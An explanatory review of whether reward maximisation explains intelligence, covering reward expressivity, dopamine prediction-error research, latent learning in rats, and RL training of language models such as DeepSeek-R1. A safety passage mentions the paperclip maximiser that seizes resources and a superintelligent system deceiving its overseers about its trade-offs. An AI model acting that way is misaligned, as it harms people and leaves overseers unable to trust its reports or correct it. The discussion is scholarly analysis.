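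Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that if a goal has one infinitely bad outcome but satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, its utilities are pairs of numbers. Safe outcomes get 0 followed by an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets −1 followed by 0. The agent compares the averages of the first numbers, which depend only on the probability of the unsafe outcome, and uses the second numbers only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. Under mild conditions on discounting, such an agent still has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor random choices, unlike some agents that must keep an average within a limit.

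An agent with a short, fixed list of options doesn't need the pair because, according to a proof in *VSPO* (2026), a single large enough weight on the priority will select the right option. The formula still has to be chosen carefully. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on nine criteria, five of which are meant to take priority. Its formula counts only those five if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. So an idea that meets three priority criteria and all four lesser ones scores 7, while an idea that meets all nine scores 5. Giving each priority criterion 5 points and each lesser one 1 point would have preserved the order.

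People also hold absolute priorities less often than they say they do. A delivery robot that put safety before everything else would never leave the depot if each trip carried a one-in-a-billion risk of hurting someone. Most of us accept risks of that size for something as minor as buying ice cream. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

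Some goals depend on what an agent could do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate give the example of telling a robot to always be able to return to its starting point. Suppose two robots make the same journey through identical-looking buildings, but in one building a door locks behind the robot. Neither tries to go back, so their histories are the same, yet only one has obeyed. Bowling and colleagues' framework can't express such goals because it relies on preferences over histories. A designer who knows the building could penalise the robot for using the door that locks. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward works in every environment, and having to find every one-way door in advance removes much of the benefit of a robot that learns.

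### One number or several

Vamplew and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent needs a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said in *Reward is enough* that a single number, or scalar, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. This is correct for weighted combinations when the weights are fixed. If an agent values speed twice as much as comfort, its reward can be twice the speed score plus the comfort score. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states this equivalence in general.

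Weighted sums can't represent every reasonable trade-off, however. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme routes will score at least 5 and the balanced route will score 4. Yet a passenger with a bad back and a train to catch may well want the balanced route. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. A Markov reward therefore usually can't express goals such as doing as well as possible on the worst-served objective or meeting as many targets as possible.

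The designer could still reward the taxi with the lower of its two scores at the end of each trip. The balanced route would then get 4 and the others 0. This reward is a single number but not a weighted sum, and the state has to track both scores during the trip. Silver and colleagues are therefore right if the state can include whatever the goal depends on; otherwise, Vamplew and colleagues are. The exception is a strict order of priorities, which violates continuity however much memory the state includes.

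Vector rewards can also solve the two-room problem without memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses two rewards and sets a minimum return for each. Red earns 0 of both, while green earns 1 of the first and −1 of the second. At γ = 0.9, the first reward's total is 0 if both rooms are red, 10 if both are green, and 4.7 or 5.3 if they differ. The minimums are 2 for the first reward and −8 for the second, so the first reward's total must be between 2 and 8. Only policies that give the rooms different colours meet this requirement.

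Miura proves that such minimums can pick out any set of acceptable policies, provided that no policy makes random choices and the unacceptable policies lead to different behaviour from the acceptable ones. But the proof allows one reward for every unacceptable policy, and a robot with two colours and 20 rooms has over a million policies. A vector that long may be little more than a list of prohibitions. Minimums can also fail when policies make random choices. A two-room robot that picks its colour by tossing a coin on each visit has an expected green total of 5, so it passes, even though its rooms often match. Rewarding the robot for changing colour avoids this problem, because a robot that tosses coins would get only half the maximum return.

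The more persuasive arguments for vectors are practical. If the taxi's owner decides that energy now matters more than speed, an agent that has learned about each objective separately can change its policy almost at once, whereas an agent that has only received the total has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including learning, imitation and even the development of language. They doubt that it is enough for the full range of human language use, such as persuading a friend without losing their trust. But this example doesn't require two rewards, because keeping a friend's trust brings a lot of future reward. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did through evolution, and argue only that building them in is more practical.

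They also object on safety grounds that the pebble collector in *Reward is enough* closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They propose that designers give agents explicit objectives for safety and ethics. The agent would learn good policies for many possible trade-offs between objectives. In a repeated cycle, overseers would choose a trade-off, watch the results and adjust it if they disliked them. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory whose system had never had to weigh an animal's life against production, the system could detect that it lacked information about which trade-off people want, and shut down or ask. Afterwards it could report how it had traded one objective against another.

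Separate objectives make a system easier to inspect and correct, but they don't by themselves make it safe. A machine with one reward for pebbles and another for paperclips would be no safer than a machine with only one of those rewards. The protection comes from including human welfare among the objectives, and a single reward can also do this by including a heavy penalty for harm. If the designers forget an objective, it will be missing from a vector of rewards just as it would be from a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, in which case its reports about trade-offs would be of little use.

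Developers face a version of this choice when they train systems on human judgements. The usual method combines people's comparisons into one reward, which can mix up criteria such as accuracy and politeness. *LEMUR* learns a separate reward from each stream of feedback. It then trains a range of policies with different trade-offs, so developers don't have to decide in advance how much each reward counts.

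### Reward as one language for goals

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences they represent, much as a sentence gets its meaning from the state of affairs it describes. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same goal, just as an active sentence and its passive counterpart can describe the same state of affairs.

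Small changes in how a reward is worded can also change the goal it expresses. Suppose a runner wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards every improvement on the previous day's time. The runner can collect more rewards by alternating slow and fast days indefinitely. Penalising each setback by the right amount removes this incentive and restores the original goal.

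On this view, Markov reward is one of several languages for expressing goals. Abel and Ho's list also includes average reward, limits on averages, lexicographic priorities, being satisfied with "good enough", and logical statements about what must happen and when. They rate most of these as more expressive than Markov reward. The great advantage of Markov reward is that it is easy to compute with, because an agent can work out the value of a long plan one step at a time. Some of the more expressive languages lack this advantage, including, by their assessment, lexicographic priorities. RL researchers may therefore have good reasons to prefer Markov reward even if they don't believe it can express every goal.

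Their summary overstates the 2021 result, however. The original theorem shows only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The summary extends this to every finite environment, but in an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can express every possible set by favouring one action or rewarding both equally.

Even for goals that satisfy all five axioms, the theorems prove only that a suitable reward exists, and someone still has to find it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent has to pursue an approximation. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient procedure for turning preferences into a reward, but it needs the preferences as input, and few people could say how they would rank every lottery over a kitchen robot's possible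 futures.

Whether a goal can be expressed as a reward also has little to do with how intelligent an agent is. A chess beginner and a grandmaster can play for the same reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The grandmaster plays better because of a better policy and the thinking behind it, and a theorem about expressing goals explains neither. Abel and colleagues leave open for future work whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

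## Do animals and people act to maximise reward?

No engineer writes a squirrel's reward in advance, as one does for a robot, so anyone who says that squirrels maximise reward has to find that reward somewhere in the animal. The best-known evidence is that the activity of the brain cells that release dopamine fits one of RL's central equations very closely. But an animal could learn from rewards without maximising them, and it could also learn a good deal without any obvious reward.

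### Prediction errors in the brain

Many RL algorithms learn from the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected. If V is the agent's estimate of the return from a state, then each move from one state to the next produces an error:

error = reward received + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

The agent raises its estimate for the state it has just left when the error is positive and lowers it when the error is negative. This method is called temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto introduced it in the early 1980s, inspired by data on how animals learn to predict.

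In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the equation with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons dropped below their normal firing rate at the moment the juice should have come.

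The equation produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and after each trial the agent corrects its estimate of the light's value by half the error. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so assume the wait before it has a value of 0. The error when the light comes on is then 0.9 times the light's value, and the error when the juice is due is the juice received minus the light's value.

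| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trained, but no juice | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The equation also explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

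This is good evidence that brains use something like an RL algorithm, but prediction errors only improve an animal's predictions, and an animal that predicts well could still settle for less than the best reward. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) tries to explain why animals would seek the best one. Rodents and monkeys repeat actions that make their dopamine neurons fire, even when an experimenter triggers the firing directly. Each reward also raises the animal's expectations, so the same reward causes a smaller burst of firing next time, and only a better reward restores it. Schultz argues that this draws animals towards the best rewards available, and that it may also make them restless and greedy.

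Some of Schultz's evidence comes from monkeys choosing between a safe amount of juice and a gamble. When a monkey chose the two equally often, its dopamine neurons responded to them about equally, although the safe option contained more juice than the gamble on average. So the value researchers inferred from the monkey's choices also fitted a separate measurement in its brain. The monkeys' choices satisfied completeness, transitivity and continuity, three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Schultz does not mention the fourth, independence, which is the one that many people violate. A monkey can also prefer better juice without maximising reward over its lifetime.

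### Does dopamine look forwards or backwards?

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose a serious alternative to the prediction-error account. They suggest that when something important happens, an animal learns by looking back for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain, rather than by forecasting what will follow each cue. Suppose a mouse remembers a tone before 9 of its last 10 rewards. If it heard the tone 12 times, it can work out that a reward follows the tone 9 times in 12, or 75%. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

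Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice in eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the first, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. The dopamine response to the sugar rose in every mouse, but according to the prediction-error theory, it should start high and then fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. In another test, mice had learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and the researchers then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice quickly adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. Under the prediction-error theory, it should have fallen, because a later reward makes the tone less valuable.

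The main reply is Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour meant a 75% chance of water. Some of the mice then began to get extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water after a second odour. Only the mice that got extra water without warning licked less in response to the first odour, and their dopamine response to it also fell much more. A simple backward-looking measure, the share of rewards that followed the first odour, cannot explain this because it was the same in both groups.

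The prediction-error equation can explain why unannounced water matters: the water makes the wait between trials more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement on waiting. Explaining why announced water matters less requires the right assumptions about how a mouse divides up the time between trials. If the mouse has a perfect clock, for example, the equation wrongly predicts a similar fall in both groups. Modellers therefore have a lot of freedom to choose assumptions that fit the results, much as adding the last colour to the state fixed the problem with the two-room robot. Qian and colleagues partly answer this worry. They trained neural networks with the same learning rule, and the networks developed suitable states without anyone specifying them.

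A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result as reaffirming the prediction-error theory. But *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) suggests that the mice may have treated both odours as the same kind of cue. If so, every reward in the announced group still followed a cue, and the backward-looking account could explain why the mice kept licking.

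*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) raises a different problem for standard models, which assume that animals learn more when a cue and reward are paired more often in the same period. In mice, the amount learned from each reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. By this rule, a mouse learns as much from six pairings ten minutes apart as from sixty pairings one minute apart.

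Both sides agree that animals learn what leads to reward but disagree about how. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the brain's learning resembles temporal-difference learning less than most neuroscientists thought. But an animal that has learned the causes of food can still use that knowledge to get as much food as possible.

Dopamine neurons also do not all carry the same signal. The neurons in the 1997 study responded fairly uniformly, which suited the idea of one number broadcast across the brain. Later studies found some that respond to new things, threats or movement, according to *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021). In a recent model, summarised in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024), different neurons calculate different prediction errors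 because they receive information about different features of the world. One neuron might use what the animal sees, and another where it is.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, count feature-specific signals as evidence against a single-number reward. That goes too far, because the model divides the information neurons use to predict reward, but the reward itself could still be a single number.

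### Learning without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats need a reward to learn. They ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end and another never did. The third found food only from the eleventh day on.

The rats that always got food made steadily fewer wrong turns, while the unfed rats improved only a little. Once the third group found food, its errors fell sharply, and within a day or two it was doing at least as well as the rats that had always been fed. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to show it.

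The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of reward. Rats may enjoy exploring, or be glad to get out of the maze. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the persistent claim that such experiments prove "unequivocally" that learning needs no reinforcement.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) recounts an older experiment that helps to separate these possibilities. Karn and Munn let two groups of rats explore a maze without food. They removed rats in the first group when they reached the place where food would later be, and rats in the second from anywhere in the maze after a similar time. The first group later learned the route to the food fastest, so being removed at that place may have worked as a reward. But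 the second group still learned faster than rats with no experience of the maze, even though their removal could not have rewarded any particular route.

RL researchers can explain latent learning by separating what an agent knows about places from what it knows about rewards. Menezes and colleagues use a method called the successor representation, in which the agent learns how often each place leads to every other, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the agent always walks from A to B to the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting from A, a visit to the goal two steps later counts as 0.81. While the goal is empty, A has no value. When the agent finds food worth 5 at the goal, it can multiply 0.81 by 5 to give A a value of 4.05 without relearning the maze.

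Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents 50 trials without reward, during which the agents learned by predicting where they would go next. The researchers then put a reward at the goal, and these agents learned to reach it faster than agents without the earlier trials. How the agents had explored also mattered, much as it did for real rats. So latent learning counts against the view that animals learn only from reward, but it is not a counterexample to RL as a whole.

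Animals can learn from very few rewards. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, found that mice learned the way to a reward after finding it about ten times, although getting there was as hard as picking the right option from about 1,000. Dopamine may also contribute to this kind of learning. Rats normally learn that one neutral stimulus follows another, but not if researchers suppress their dopamine neurons as the first stimulus gives way to the second. Some of the brain's prediction errors may therefore concern events unrelated to reward.

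Tolman concluded that rats form a mental map of the maze. Latent learning doesn't require such a map, and some of the evidence for one is weak. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) found that Tolman's experiment on whether rats can work out new shortcuts replicates poorly.

### Where an animal's reward would come from

Homeostatic theories derive reward from the body's needs. The body has set points, such as a normal temperature and blood sugar level, and departing from them creates a drive to return. In a theory Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, an event is rewarding to the extent that it reduces this drive.

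In a simple version, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal 4 units short of food has a drive of 16. Eating one unit reduces this to 9, a reward of 7. The next three units bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1, and another after that would bring −1. This explains why the same food is worth more to a hungry animal, and why animals stop eating. The drives for food, water and warmth can also be added into one number, so having several needs doesn't by itself rule out a single reward.

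It is harder to explain why people do crosswords in terms of bodily needs. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed in 2019 that animals and people track how far they are from many kinds of desired state and try to reduce the distance. This extends the homeostatic idea beyond the body, but researchers still need to explain where the desired states come from.

Curiosity is a good test of whether people act to maximise reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) examines the desire to know one particular thing. A reader who comes across an unexplained stain in a detective story wants to know how it got there, and other new facts don't satisfy that desire. Once the reader finds out, the curiosity ends and the page with the answer loses its appeal. A reward for this kind of curiosity therefore has to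 depend on what the reader already knows. It differs from a general bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, like the one that helped agents with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Ady and colleagues also emphasise that people deliberately put themselves in situations that will make them curious. A simple homeostatic account, in which an unanswered question is like hunger and people aim only to have as few as possible, doesn't easily explain why anyone buys a detective story. Ady and colleagues nevertheless built a simple RL agent that shows the properties they describe, including a learned preference for places that make it curious. So RL can accommodate this sort of curiosity, but only after somebody has worked out what curiosity is like.

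People can also decide what counts as success. A child walking to school may resolve not to step on any cracks, and stepping on one then counts as a failure. Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that a person's goals affect all the main parts of an RL problem: what the person notices about a situation, which actions they consider, and which outcomes they find rewarding. An ordinary RL agent starts with these already settled. The child may have chosen the game to satisfy some deeper reward, such as enjoying a challenge, but a theory of that reward should help to predict which game the child will choose.

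### Fitness is not a signal

Animals receive tastes, pains and other signals that tended to go along with reproduction in their ancestors' lives. They don't receive evolutionary fitness itself as a reward signal, even though animals that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes. A squirrel, for example, can't learn from how many great-grandchildren it has, because that result arrives after its death.

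These signals don't always match what improves an animal's fitness. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, and Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that they often prefer this to food or sex. A rat with that preference gets plenty of reward but will leave few descendants. In his 2024 paper, Schultz avoids this sort of problem by excluding addictive drugs from the rewards that animals maximise, arguing that they hijack the brain's reward mechanisms without reliably benefiting the animal. However, this changes the meaning of reward from what drives the dopamine system to what is good for the animal.

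Natural selection also does not require animals to get the most reward possible. Schultz writes that only individuals who get the best rewards will survive selection, particularly during shortages. But an animal usually needs only to do well enough to survive and reproduce, and chance also affects which genes spread. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1956 that organisms "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough, and do not generally optimise.

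Hamidi and Deacon revise all three dogmas that Abel and colleagues described, and apply Simon's idea to the ones about learning and reward. They agree that learning should mean adaptation, and argue that adaptation includes searching for novelty with no fixed objective as well as improving at known tasks. In some computer models of evolution, any variant that passes a minimum test survives, and passing by a wide margin gives no further advantage. Hamidi and Deacon think that animals' drives work in a similar way. A bacterium has to keep its temperature, acidity and salt within certain limits, but gains nothing by maximising any of them.

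On the missing theory of the agent, they argue that rewards depend on set points, set points come from evolution, and evolution can begin only once something maintains and copies itself. They trace this ability to pairs of chemical processes that keep each other going. They admit they have not shown how anything similar would work in a brain, so this part of the paper does little to show whether animals maximise reward.

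### Minimum requirements

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that biological goals violate two of the five axioms behind the reward hypothesis. They say completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank. This argument is weak because the axiom applies to the preferences of one agent or designer. A grasshopper could rank all its own options even if nobody can rank it against grass.

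Their argument about independence is better. Suppose that each day a bird can either gather 10 units of food in the open, with a 2% chance that a hawk catches it, or hide and get nothing. If its goal is to get as much food as it can while keeping its average risk to at most 1%, it should go out on half the days, chosen at random. A single reward could instead count the food and subtract a penalty if the hawk catches the bird. If the penalty is below 500, the bird should always go out, and if it is above 500, it should always hide. At exactly 500 all choices are equally good, so no penalty makes going out half the time better than both always going out and always hiding.

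However, staying within healthy limits on average doesn't keep an animal alive. A person whose body temperature was 27°C half the time and 47°C the other half would die, even though the average is a healthy 37°C. A defender of reward can therefore include the bird's energy reserves in the state and give it a reward of 1 for every day it stays alive. The best policy may then be to go out when reserves are low and hide when they are high. The bird might go out half the time under this policy, but it wouldn't need to choose at random, and its goal would satisfy independence. Hamidi and Deacon themselves accept that a fixed combination of drives can be one reward, and that the state can include changes in how much each drive matters.

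Researchers can test this answer by weighing the bird before it chooses, so it does more than redescribe the bird's behaviour. If fat birds went out as often as thin ones, that would be evidence against it. The successor representation is also more than a redescription, because researchers can use it to predict which kind of exploration will help a rat most. Even the difference between maximising and satisficing is testable in principle. A bird that maximised its chance of survival would keep storing food for as long as this made starvation even slightly less likely, whereas a satisficing bird would stop once it had enough.

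The answer explains nothing if we choose the state or reward only after seeing the behaviour. If the satisficing bird sits on a branch all afternoon, we can always say that it finds rest rewarding. This is informative if researchers have measured how tired the bird was or shown that it would give up food to rest. Otherwise, it is open to Chomsky's complaint about Skinner's use of "reinforcement". A hunger striker refuses food that any homeostatic theory would count as highly rewarding. We can say that the striker finds justice more rewarding than food, but if the refusal is our only evidence, we have just described the refusal again.

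## What have language models shown about learning with and without reward?

Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a cleaner test of *Reward is enough* than animals are. Developers choose the signals that train a language model, so they know which parts of its training used reward and which didn't. Scientists have to infer a squirrel's reward from its brain and behaviour.

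In 2021, Silver and colleagues credited text prediction by large language models with progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue, which researchers had often treated as separate problems. But they doubted that prediction would be enough for general intelligence. Prediction doesn't tell an agent how to act, and a system that imitates people may never get beyond what people already do. They also expected offline learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of data without acting, to work only for problems that the data already largely solve. A huge data set of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

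### Ability from prediction

Pretraining is offline learning on an enormous scale. The model reads existing text and, at every point, gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples.

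During pretraining, a language model's predictions don't affect which word comes next in the text. Calling a low penalty for prediction errors a reward would make pretraining reward maximisation only in the trivial sense that a program that prints 7s maximises a reward for printing 7s.

Pretrained models could nevertheless translate, summarise, write programs and answer exam questions without separate training for each. The best explanation parallels the argument of Silver and colleagues that a system needs many abilities to maximise reward in a rich environment. Similarly, a system needs many abilities to predict varied text well. For example, a model can better predict the next move in the record of a chess game if it keeps track of the pieces, and the last line of a sum if it can add.

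This doesn't refute claim (b), that reward is enough to produce intelligence, because there may be more than one way to produce it. But "Reward is enough" (2021) also claims that all intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A pretrained model has knowledge, language and some ability to generalise, which are all on the paper's list of abilities, but it didn't acquire any of them to get reward.

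Defenders can reply that people wrote the text while pursuing their own goals, so the model is copying what reward-seekers worked out. This is partly true, since pretraining would achieve nothing without the writers. However, the reply works only if people maximise reward, and the evidence from animals and people hasn't settled whether they do. The reply also explains only how the abilities first arose, since the model that inherits them still isn't using them to maximise anything.

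If a model can predict what a competent person would do next, a program can carry out the prediction, so the objection that prediction doesn't tell an agent how to act was weaker than it looked. But a pretrained model predicts what an incompetent person would do just as easily. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

In a 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that if intelligence was a cake, learning without labels was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. For several years, the progress of language models seemed to confirm this ranking.

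### How reward came back

Reward first returned as a way of making models helpful. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then learns by RL to write answers with high scores. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model on human demonstrations and comparisons, and reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model probably didn't have more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at doing what people asked.

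This success is weak support for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Silver and colleagues expected abilities to arise from rewards that nobody had chosen for the purpose, whereas these raters rewarded good answers directly. The raters' judgements are also subjective. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts them with rewards in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on such rewards is called RL with verifiable rewards.

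The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a pretrained model by RL without first showing it any worked solutions, because they suspected that human examples would limit what it could discover. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, and the model could reason in any way before answering.

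The algorithm compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The Atari agent also lacked rewards to learn from in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

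Guo and colleagues tested the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its average score rose from 15.6% before RL to 77.9% after it. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. During training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one point it began using the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its reasoning.

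Nobody had rewarded checking itself, so this looks like an ability that arose because it helped to get a reward, as Silver and colleagues predicted. But the reward didn't produce a broad set of abilities. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and scored only 24.7% on a test of general helpfulness. To make the more rounded DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added examples of conversational reasoning and other writing, as well as rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored 87.6% on the helpfulness test, but its AIME score of 79.8% was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's. Silver and colleagues could fairly object that they had a richer environment in mind than a stream of exam questions.

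### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Many people took R1-Zero's results to show that RL could teach language models to reason, as it had taught AlphaGo Zero new ways to play Go. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should outperform the base model, the version before RL, however many attempts both get.

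In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable settings) on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps of RL | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the model could solve fewer problems overall. Given repeated attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23, while a version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, and concluded that current RL methods make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

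A correct answer counted by pass@k could be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues allowed on this exam. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. For five of the six AIME problems that they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

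Their results are less uniform than their conclusion, however. When they compared six RL algorithms on an easier set of 500 problems, all six trained models solved slightly more than the base model in 256 attempts. Three of the six also did so on the harder test problems. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model never solved. These differences are small, but they show that RL doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

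*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some on a test separate from the training material. But as training went on, the model also became unable to solve some problems it had once solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The overall score can therefore fall even while RL makes new problems solvable. Restricting training to the hardest problems, those with no correct answer in eight attempts, raised the model's pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's. Such problems can still provide a reward, because a model that fails eight times may succeed on a later attempt.

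Whether the newly solvable problems show a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems that seemed impossible for the base model were probably ones it could solve, but very rarely. In principle, a base model assigns some tiny probability to every possible proof. If that counted as having the ability, no training could add a new one. But raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in three would be a new ability for any practical purpose.

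The process is easier to study in chess, because researchers can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning about positions, and then used RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if a model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes took a correct move with a probability below 5% and made it one of the model's three most likely moves. But it also strengthened some wrong moves that were already likely, which helps to explain why the larger models solved more puzzles on the first attempt but hardly any more when given 16 attempts.

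Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for the improvement from RL. They ran a base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model wrote the solutions, but whenever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the program used the RL model's choice. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the RL model usually did, recovered 35% by itself.

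The RL model had learned where a change of direction would help, which is a real skill even if the base model can produce most of what follows. Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, and this didn't reproduce the benefit of the RL model's later choices. A small share of choices can reflect a lot of learning. If a chess master chose one move in 25 for a club player, the player might win many more games, but that wouldn't mean the master knew only 4% more about chess.

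The two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. Mixing in the base model therefore restored some useful variety that the RL model had lost. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that repeated attempts and a good checker can help with problems that a model solves only occasionally, so a model that can no longer solve them is less useful for search even if its average score improves.

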